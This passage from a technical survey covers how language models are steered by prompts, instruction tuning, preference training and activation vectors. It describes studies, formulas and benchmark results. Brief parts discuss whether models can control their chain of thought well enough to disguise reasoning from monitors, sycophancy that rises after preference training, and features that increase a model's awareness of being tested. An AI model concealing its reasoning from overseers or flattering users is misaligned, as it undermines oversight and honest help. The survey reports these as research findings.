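Part of the asymmetry may arise because the model has less room to rise than to fall. A model that already answers in line with a trait 80% of the time can rise by at most 0.2 but fall by 0.8. Miehling and colleagues call this room the steering capacity, but their index divides the change from baseline by the whole scale instead of by this capacity. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct can fall by 0.56 on average, its average baseline must be at least 0.56, which leaves room to rise by at most 0.44. Its rise of 0.22 could therefore be anywhere from half to all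 of the possible increase. A fair comparison of two models on this index also needs their baselines.

More statements usually moved a model further, but the effect levelled off, and it did so sooner in the more advanced models. On some traits the effect reversed, most clearly for Phi-3-medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that defences against jailbreaks that put many examples in a prompt might explain this. Changing the number of statements is therefore not a reliable way to control a model either. The test also uses yes-or-no answers, which may not match what a model writes when it answers freely, though a small check with open questions on agreeableness was consistent with the index.

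### What people manage to get

In these tests a program supplied the prompts. Vafa and colleagues asked how well people do when they have something particular in mind. Let $r(x)$ be how well an output $x$ serves the user's goal, $X$ the set of all possible outputs, $S$ the set that the model can produce, and $h$ the output that the user ends up with. The user's total shortfall then splits into two parts:

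$$\max_{x \in X} r(x) - r(h) = \underbrace{\max_{x \in X} r(x) - \max_{x \in S} r(x)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{x \in S} r(x) - r(h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

The first gap is large if the model can't produce what the user wants, and the second is large if it can but the user doesn't find a prompt that produces it. Ordinary user tests don't separate the two, because a disappointed user doesn't know which gap caused the problem.

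Vafa and colleagues separate what a model can produce from how well people can steer it. They sample an output from a model, show it to a person, and ask the person to get the same model to produce it again. The model has just produced this output, so the producibility gap is zero and any shortfall is a failure of steering. Other people then judge how close the result is to the original.

Most of the evidence concerns images. Participants had five attempts to reproduce each of 554 pictures, using ten image generators in all. Raters found the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time and very satisfactory 10% of the time. Practice helped little, as the fifth attempt was closer than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

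A further test suggests that much of the progress people did make was luck. Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each person's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing either picture. With as many attempts as the person had, the model's best variation achieved 52% of the person's improvement from first attempt to best, and with twenty attempts it achieved 87%. People seem to have been trying out wordings more than learning how the generator responds to them.

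In a test of language models, 62 participants worked on 118 headlines. Each saw an original news headline and a version that the model had rewritten in a certain style, and had five attempts to get the model to reproduce that version from the original. Raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results. The last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and performed similarly.

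The result for headlines is harder to apply to everyday use than the result for images. The study barred participants from using the words that were new in the target headline, because otherwise they could have dictated it. A real user who knows the words can type them. The study therefore measures how well people can convey a style by describing it. Raters also judged closeness to one target headline, when others might have suited a real user just as well.

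A small steerability gap also doesn't make a model good, since a model that could produce only one headline would have no gap. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image generator to fewer random seeds, people steered it more successfully, but it could produce a smaller range of images. The researchers got better results by letting people choose between suggested variations of a picture instead of rewriting the prompt, and by training the system that made the suggestions. The average improvement more than doubled, which suggests that part of the gap comes from having to put a picture into words.

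### Side effects of a request

Chang and colleagues found something similar without human participants. They took texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts, and film and television synopses, and used simple rules to score each one on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. In the main test, they paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals. Each goal was to change three of these attributes and leave the fourth unchanged.

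Every model tested produced large side effects. Llama3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, the best of any model on a single attempt. It is worth working out what such a number means. Suppose a text has reading difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.4, and the user wants difficulty 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model delivers difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.7. It has missed the requested change by 0.1 out of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. But the text has also moved by 0.3 in a direction nobody asked for, and orthogonality is

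$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.71$$

A score of about 0.7 thus means that the text changed as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount, but their side effects hardly shrank. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The prompts had a real effect, since Llama3.3-70B's median total error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for results placed at random.

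When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama3.3-70B also tended to make it more formal. The two often go together in ordinary writing, but the scoring rules allow one to change without the other. The median error was 0.404 for requests that matched this tendency and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as making a text harder to read but less formal.

None of the phrasings that Chang and colleagues tried eliminated the side effects, including the one that improved miscalibration. Sampling worked better. When they had Llama3.1-8B write four versions and kept the one with the smallest error, the median error fell to 0.404, below the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one version. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did, so part of its error was what Vafa and colleagues call a steerability gap. Closing the gap this way takes a lot of computation,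 since each doubling of the number of versions reduced the median error by at most 0.031, and it requires a scorer that can identify the best version.

Training the model on the task helped more, but it changes the weights, so it is no longer prompting. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, cut Llama3.1-8B's mean error from 0.300 to 0.119. Mean orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The figure before training is misleadingly low because the model just copied the source text in 13% of cases, which has no side effects but doesn't do what the user asked.

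### Chain-of-thought controllability

Many recent models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Its tokens join the context, so the model divides its attention between them and the user's instructions. *When Thinking Fails*, a 2025 paper that tested 15 models, found that explicit reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions, and that models attended less to the constraints in the prompt when they reasoned first.

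Instructions can also be about the model's reasoning. OpenAI defines chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability as "a reasoning model's ability to control properties of its CoT". The controller in this definition is the model itself, rather than an outside agent as in control engineering. In practice, though, the tests measure instruction following. A user asks for a certain kind of reasoning, and a grader checks whether the model complied.

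An early benchmark, *ReasonIF* (2025), asked for things like reasoning in a given language or within a given length. Even the best of the open models tested complied in fewer than 25% of cases. CoT-Control, which Yueh-Han and colleagues published in 2026, pairs problems from existing benchmarks with instructions such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. It has over 13,000 tasks. OpenAI used it to test several models and gave these scores in the system card for GPT-5.5 and the later one for GPT-6 Astra:

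| Model | Length of reasoning | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 50,000 characters | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 50,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first three rows can't be compared with the last three, because long reasoning is harder to control than short reasoning. Scores rise steeply across the last three. When asked to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning on a physics problem, GPT-6 Astra did so from the first word and got the answer right. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to follow the instruction, but didn't follow it. A low score can reassure people who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, since it suggests that the model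 would also have trouble disguising that reasoning.

An instruction can change a model's token probabilities without changing them enough to make the model comply, as in the toy example with Lyon. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) looked at the probabilities behind the failures of two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. With instructions alone, these averaged only 0.078 and 0.029 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. Both models almost always begin their reasoning with "Okay". Every instruction examined this way, such as one to write in capitals, made suitable first tokens more likely. But the total probability of all suitable tokens stayed below 0.25% on average, and in Qwen3-32B the probability of "Okay" fell only from 99.89% to 99.40%.

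Van Deventer and colleagues also found that the score combines at least two abilities. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding something to their reasoning, such as a marker before each sentence, also tended to be good at changing its style (the average correlation among these tasks was 0.61). Leaving something out, such as a particular word, had an average correlation of −0.29 with the adding and style tasks, so a model with a high overall score may still be poor at keeping a word out of its reasoning. The ability to leave things out probably matters more to anyone worried about concealment.

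## Instruction tuning: training a model to respond to prompts

A request in a prompt works only if the model tends to act on requests. Training on ordinary text does little to create this tendency, because a web page with the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" might well continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Instruction tuning makes the tiramisu recipe the more likely continuation.

### The procedure

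Researchers call the initial training pretraining, and its product a base model. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the loss that instruction tuning then minimises. For $k$ pairs of an instruction $x_i$ and a response $y_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

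The inner sum covers only the response tokens, so the model receives the instruction as input but isn't trained to predict it. Special markers in the text show where the user's message ends and the response begins. If the model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss for that pair is $-\log 0.36 \approx 1.02$. Raising the first two probabilities to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.32.

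The term "instruction tuning" comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021). They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and trained a model with 137 billion parameters, which they called FLAN, on the mixture. To test it on a type of task, they used a copy that had not been tuned on any datasets of that type. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions gave much worse results on new tasks. However, in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning worsened performance on new tasks.

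In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues replaced academic tasks with requests that OpenAI's customers had typed. Contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, then ranked model outputs for another 33,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the resulting InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, which suggests that small models can benefit from this training.

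Preference training of this kind usually follows instruction tuning. It rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

where $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward. With $\beta = 5$, its probability rises to 62%, and with $\beta = 50$ to 99.3%. Strong training can thus turn a slight preference among raters into a near certainty.

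A common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning in which a program checks each response against a rule, for instance whether a maths answer is right. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used instruction tuning, then DPO, then rule-checked reinforcement learning. All training after pretraining is usually called post-training, and many papers call a model "instruction-tuned" when it has had all of it.

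### The same request before and after tuning

Suppose the company that wants formal answers gives a base model the prompt "Reply formally: when does the shop open?" The model might answer, or it might continue the text as if it were an exercise sheet, adding "Reply casually: when does the shop close?" The company can still get formal text from the base model, for example by giving it the opening of a formal letter to continue. After instruction tuning, simply asking for a formal or casual reply is usually enough, so the company can change the style from one customer to the next without changing the weights.

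Instruction tuning changes how a model responds to requests in general, while each prompt still specifies the behaviour wanted. Tuning probably greatly expands the set of behaviours that plain requests can produce. The set may hardly change if any text at all is allowed as input, because the base model could already produce formal letters, for example, when given the right text.

The company could also fine-tune a model on formal replies alone, whatever the prompt says. This does choose the target. Some invented figures for the share of formal replies show the difference:

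| | Asked to be formal | Asked to be casual | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 95% | 5% | 70% |
| Model fine-tuned to be formal | 99% | 90% | 99% |

Instruction following is an ability, which the table shows as the difference between the first two columns. The last column shows the default, which is what the model does when nobody specifies a behavior. Instruction tuning is a procedure that usually produces this ability, but it also gives the model defaults that come from the style of the training responses and the raters' preferences.

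Some of these defaults are unwelcome. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Such a default is a poor guide to controllability, because a model that flatters by default may still stop when asked.

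### Following instructions without instruction tuning

Hewitt and colleagues showed that a model can learn to follow instructions without instruction tuning. They tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 instruction-response pairs and had a language model judge its replies against those of other versions, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time against the tuned model, and 43.3% after training on the same responses with the instructions deleted.

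This "response tuning" contains no information about which response belongs to which instruction, so the model must have learned that in pretraining. In a further test that supports this, the base model gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. But the base model lacks a tendency to produce responses of this kind rather than other continuations.

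Much odder training also worked, though less well. A model trained only to write poems from their titles won 22.9% of comparisons, and it answered ordinary questions in prose. One trained only on school maths problems won 23.7%. Training on chess games didn't help, and the model answered nearly everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues got a score of 24.4% without any training, by multiplying the base model's token probabilities by those from three handwritten rules. The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, changed the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, and penalised repetition.

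A win rate near 24% is far below the 50% that would mean equal performance, so explicit instruction tuning is clearly worth doing. But a company that fine-tunes a base model on formal letters can't assume the model will write only formal letters. It may behave as a general chatbot, and Hewitt and colleagues advise testing it as one.

One objection is that Llama-2's pretraining text may have contained instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues repeated the tests on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any, and response tuning scored 43.7%. The objection is stronger for recent models. Ettinger and colleagues intentionally added instruction data late in Olmo 3's base training to prepare it for post-training, so a "base model" in a current paper may already have had some instruction tuning.

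Tests of instruction following have a similar problem. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, uses a program to check whether responses obey instructions about things like format or required words. Some developers train on IFEval-style constraints, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for one recipe, so a high score can partly reflect practice on the same kinds of instruction. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3 32B scores 86.5 on IFEval but only 37.3 on IFBench, another test of precise instructions. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench.

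### In-context steerability

Post-training can also weaken a model's response to other information in a prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of worked examples. In capability elicitation, the examples show the model which existing skill to use, such as translation. The other use requires what the paper calls in-context steerability, the ability to change output probabilities in response to new information. For example, to write an email in a particular user's style, the model has to follow the samples in the prompt rather than its defaults, because it can't have learned that style in pretraining.

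Sorensen and colleagues collected over 90 tasks of this second kind, many of which involve predicting one person's answers from that person's earlier ones. They compared the base and released post-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, trying several prompt formats on the latter and keeping the best. Across 76 comparisons, accuracy was significantly lower after post-training in 35, about the same in 33 and higher in 7. On eight ordinary capability benchmarks, it was higher in 8 of 24 comparisons, the same in 13 and lower in 2. (Both sets of counts fall one short of their totals.)

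They also measured the loss on each answer, given the task description $z$ and the earlier answers:

$$-\log p(y_k \mid z, y_0, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

After post-training, Gemma's loss on one task, predicting individuals' answers to a values survey, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%, yet its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. The post-trained model was about as good at picking the most likely answer but far too confident in it. This hardly matters for someone who wants a single best guess, but it would badly distort a simulation of the spread of opinion in a population.

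The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from the base model and trains it on sequences that contain a task description and many examples from the same source in random order. The loss covers only the outputs. Before the first output, the model has only the description to predict from, so it minimizes the loss by spreading probability over all the plausible answers. With each further example, it must adjust those probabilities to fit the source.

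On tasks from sources not used in training, Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and the same loss in the other. Accuracy was mostly unchanged. When given only a description of an open-ended task and asked for 100 answers, Spectrum-tuned models gave an average of 36.7 different valid ones, compared with 11.7 for the released post-trained models and 5.8 for the base models.

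Spectrum-tuned models were more steerable in context than the released versions but somewhat worse at following instructions, often ignoring requirements such as "in five words". This is good evidence that in-context steerability and instruction following are distinct abilities. The Spectrum-tuned models also did worse on general benchmarks.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may damage steerability because it includes too many tasks with a single right answer. One of their own experiments gives this explanation little support. Training on 3,900 sequences of such tasks reduced the variety of outputs, but it left steerability about as good as training on 3,900 sequences of their own data in the same many-example format. The damage is largely reversible. When they applied Spectrum Tuning to the released post-trained models, the average multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 to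 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models.

### Training pressure and the loss of steerability

Released models differ from their base models in too many ways to show what causes the loss, so Dierking and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They defined in-context steerability slightly differently, as whether a model adopts a view when the prompt explicitly tells it to. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individual choice and duty to a group. For each of six such contrasts, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which is what we called fine-tuning towards a fixed trait above.

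A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions in both directions. Before training, 88% of questions were steerable for Llama-3.1. That share fell to 27% after 48 training steps and to 0.9% after three passes through the data. By then, the model also chose the trained side on almost every new question when given no instruction. The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

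These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and the effect was weaker in free text. When the model was told to argue against its training, its score for following the instruction fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, so it could still argue for a view that it no longer selected from a list.

The effect of training pressure on steerability differed between setups. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default shifted almost completely at every value of $\beta$ tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and fell below 25% at $\beta = 20$. A model can therefore have a strong default and remain steerable. When Llama-3.1 was trained against a reward model and then wrote free text, steerability fell as training continued, and it tended to end up lowest at the weaker settings of $\beta$.

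Much of the loss seems to come from failing to recognise the requested view. When asked which answer matched a described value, Llama-3.1 got both directions right on 76% of questions before training and 11% after. Dierking and colleagues then trained the damaged models on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose to 95%, and the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Part of this gain may come from practice on a closely related task, since recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. About 13% of the repaired models' free-text answers were invalid.

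For defaults, they propose stance-distribution matching, which lets a developer specify how often each view should appear. It subtracts a penalty from the reward objective,

$$\eta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $p$ is the mix of views in the model's responses, $q$ is the target mix, KL measures how far apart they are and a smaller $\eta$ makes the penalty stronger. In two trials this distance fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. Whether the method also preserves steerability is an open question.

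Dierking and colleagues don't claim that their one-sided training represents the post-training of real products, which mixes many aims. But ordinary instruction data can have a related effect. They cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that during instruction tuning, models first rely more on prompt information that contradicts memorised facts, and then rely on it less. More tuning could therefore make a model less likely to accept a user's statement that the capital of France is Lyon.

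The choice of data probably explains much of this. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on text supplied by the user. Models drew more on the supplied text when those examples were marked with a special token in training and later prompts included the same token. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) got a similar benefit from training on pairs whose responses had to stick strictly to supplied claims.

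### Making adherence adjustable

Instruction tuning gives users no dial for how strongly an instruction should apply. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method that adds one, starting from a definition of the degree of adherence. Take a tuned model and compute the probabilities of the next token twice, with the instruction in the prompt and without it. The distribution at adherence level $\alpha$ is

$$p_\alpha \propto p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

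Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary prompting. Suppose the next word can be formal or casual, and the instruction "be formal" raises the probability of the formal word from 20% to 60%. Then that probability is 38% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 90% at $\alpha = 2$.

Classifier-free guidance computes this directly, but it runs the model twice for every token. DIAL trains a small add-on network to imitate the result in one run. The model receives only the user's request, while the add-on receives the instruction and $\alpha$ and changes the model's activations at one layer. During training, the steered model writes a response with $\alpha$ chosen at random between 0.5 and 2. Training then adjusts only the add-on's weights to bring the steered model's token probabilities closer to $p_\alpha$.

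The add-on works out a direction $u$ and a threshold $\tau(\alpha)$ for each token. If the activation $h$ falls short of the threshold in that direction, the add-on moves it up to the threshold:

$$h' = h + \max\left(0,\ \tau(\alpha) - u \cdot h\right) u$$

It then adjusts the length of the resulting vector. It doesn't change an activation that is already past the threshold, so the size of the change depends on the model's current activations.

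On Gemma-2-9B, with 100 concepts excluded from training, the score for expressing the concept rose smoothly from 0.20 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 1.42 at $\alpha = 2$, on a scale from 0 to 2. Ordinary prompting scored 1.29. Stating the desired level as a number in the prompt did not give fine control.

Instructions that a program can check were harder. On IFEval, the same model followed every instruction in 72.8% of prompts with ordinary prompting. DIAL alone scored 44.4% at $\alpha = 1$, where a perfect imitation of prompting would have matched its score, and 53.8% at $\alpha = 2$. Combined with the written instruction, DIAL scored 76.9% at $\alpha = 1$. This combination improved on prompting in five of the six models tested, which had between 1.2 and 14 billion parameters. High values of $\alpha$ could still make responses less coherent.

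The dial also doesn't solve the calibration problem. A higher $\alpha$ gives more of the requested quality, but $\alpha = 0.5$ doesn't mean 50% formal, so the company would still have to find out which value produces the formality it wants. DIAL can't replace a model's ability to follow instructions either. If an instruction leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, $p_{\text{with}}$ equals $p_{\text{without}}$ and every value of $\alpha$ gives the same distribution.

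## Activation steering: changing internal states while the model runs

DIAL and the program of Dathathri and colleagues both compute a new change to the activations for every token. Most activation steering is simpler, because the experimenter computes one steering vector in advance and applying it requires only a single addition.

### Building and adding a vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built a vector from just two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They recorded a model's activations for each prompt at one layer and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that mentioned weddings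 from about 2% to over 90%.

Two prompts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the target, and the subtraction keeps those differences too. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is a multiple-choice question with two possible endings, the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. They run the model on both versions and record the activation at the letter. If $a_L(x,y)$ is the activation at layer $L$ for question $x$ with answer $y$, and $D$ is the set of pairs, the steering vector is

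$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-) \in D} \left[\, a_L(x, y_+) - a_L(x, y_-) \,\right]$$

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) computes a steering vector $v$ from the differences in activations between paired prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in one token, the answer letter, so almost everything else cancels out. The effect of the letter would not cancel if the desired answer were always A, so the paper assigns the letters at random. While the model writes a reply, the code adds $\lambda v$ at layer $L$, at every position after the user's prompt. A negative $\lambda$ pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour.

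Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. At some layer, formal examples have an average activation of $(3,2)$ and casual ones $(1,2)$, so

$$v = (3,2) - (1,2) = (2,0)$$

While writing a new reply, the model computes $h = (2,1)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the code replaces this with $(2,1) + 0.5\,(2,0) = (3,1)$. Suppose the rest of the model prefers the formal continuation to the casual one by the first number minus the second, which is a readout of $w = (1,-1)$. The preference score then rises from 1 to 2. More generally,

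$$w \cdot (h + \lambda v) = w \cdot h + \lambda\,(w \cdot v)$$

so each unit of $\lambda$ adds $w \cdot v = 2$, whatever $h$ was. A real model has many more layers after this point, and they don't simply add and subtract, so the same vector can affect one input strongly and another hardly at all.

Carelessly chosen data can make steering change unintended traits too. In the same example, suppose the second number reflects length and the formal examples happened to be longer, with an average of $(3,3)$. Then $v$ is $(2,1)$, the slope falls from 2 to 1, and steering towards formality also pushes towards longer replies.

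### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The activations for opposite answers began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the model, so earlier layers may not yet represent the behaviour clearly. The best depth varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found it 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral 7B, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B.

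A test that needs less computation is to convert the vector directly into token scores, using the matrix that the model applies after its last layer, and check whether the desired token scores highly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between this measure and how well steering worked at each layer. The test probably works better for a target such as "Lyon", which has an obvious token, than for formality, which is spread over many tokens.

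Experimenters must also decide at which tokens to record activations and at which to add the vector. A multiple-choice answer has one natural place to record, but a whole reply doesn't. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers recording just before the reply starts, recording at its last token, and averaging over all its tokens. Tan and colleagues added the vector only at the last position, where the model was about to choose an answer. Two interventions with the same vector and $\lambda$ can therefore still differ in where the vector is added.

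The value of $\lambda$ means little on its own. Adding a vector of length 1 is a large change to an activation of length 5 and a trivial one to an activation of length 200. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, deal with this by fixing the length of the added vector relative to $\mu_L$, the average length of the activations at that layer:

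$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu_L \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

With $c = 0.1$, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. This scaling makes strengths easier to compare across models and layers, but $c$, like DIAL's $\alpha$, doesn't calibrate the output.

### Three ways to find a direction

Taking a difference of means requires no training. The experimenter only runs the model and averages the results, which took Panickssery and colleagues less than five minutes on one GPU.

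Experimenters can also train the vector. They minimise the same loss as in instruction tuning, but keep the weights fixed and adjust only the few thousand numbers in $v$. Newer versions also train a gate that sets the steering strength for each token.

A third source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

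$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and nearly all the numbers $f_k$ are zero for any given token. Each direction $d_k$ is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts in which it is active. To steer, they add $\lambda d_k$ for a feature whose label matches the target. The label may not cover everything the feature does. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), adding features related to sycophancy made GPT-OSS-20b show more awareness of being tested, about as much as adding features related to scheming did.

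*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares many such methods on two Gemma-2 models. Trained methods generally produced more of the desired concept than untrained ones at the same level of side effects. On the 2-billion-parameter model, a difference of means raised the concept-expression score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, while A-PSR, a trained and gated method, raised it by 1.31. A-PSR also harmed fluency less, but it reduced the replies' relevance to the user's instruction more (by 0.48 points, against 0.27).

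The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the simple vectors. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, to match the setting used by several of the trained methods, and a difference of means might do better at another layer. The difference of means also kept a fairly large share of its full effect with only a few examples, whereas A-PSR needed many more.

### Steerability as a slope

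In this literature, "steerability" usually means how fast a preference score changes with $\lambda$. Tan and colleagues define the score as the difference between the model's scores for the desired and undesired answer tokens, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$m = s(y_+) - s(y_-)$$

They measure $m$ at seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, average over the questions in a dataset and fit a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line, which is 2 in the two-dimensional example. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Miehling and colleagues measure prompt steerability differently, as the distance a prompt moves the model's answers along a fixed scale.

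Tan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits and attitudes. The slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that the vector made the desired answer less likely. The average slope for a dataset can still be positive in such cases. For example, if half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1.

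Some of the variation came from the answer format. The same vector could work better when the desired answer was B rather than A, or Yes rather than No, even though the training examples were balanced. Many behaviours were unsteerable, judging by the median slope. Whether a behaviour could be steered depended more on the dataset than on the model. The vectors kept much of their effect when the prompt contained other instructions, but not for every behaviour.

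The same slope can have very different effects on the model's answers, depending on where the score started. If $m$ starts at −6 and only two answers are possible, the desired answer has a probability of about 0.2%. With a slope of 2 and $\lambda = 1.5$, the score rises to −3 and the probability to 5%, so the model still almost always gives the other answer. If $m$ starts at −1, the same slope and $\lambda$ raise the probability from 27% to 88%.

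A slope also doesn't show how far the behaviour can go. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues that a line fitted between $\lambda = -1.5$ and $1.5$ can't separate the largest attainable effect from the strength needed to attain it. One behaviour might gain 2 points per unit of $\lambda$ but stop changing at $\lambda = 1.5$, for a total of 3 points, while another with a shallower slope gains 1 point per unit up to $\lambda = 10$, for a total of 10. Steerability in this sense is a model's sensitivity to one vector over a small range, which is much narrower than controllability over a set of allowed interventions.

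### The assumption that concepts are directions

Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations makes sense only if moving in that direction strengthens the concept whatever the starting activations are. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions in this way, at least approximately. Simple steering works often enough to be evidence for the hypothesis, but the hypothesis can fail in at least two ways.

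A model may represent a single concept in several ways. Suppose formal examples come in two kinds, legal and ceremonial, with activations around $(3,2)$ and $(-1,2)$. Their average is $(1,2)$, the same as that of the casual examples, so the difference of means is zero even though the model separates all three groups.

The directions for different concepts may also overlap. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If so, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and a vector computed from a limited set of examples may partly point along nearby directions that represent other concepts.

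Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets for signs that steering would be unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering vector. He concludes that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. He also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a behaviour such as formality may not have a single direction.

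Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets, again with the slope as their measure of steerability. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

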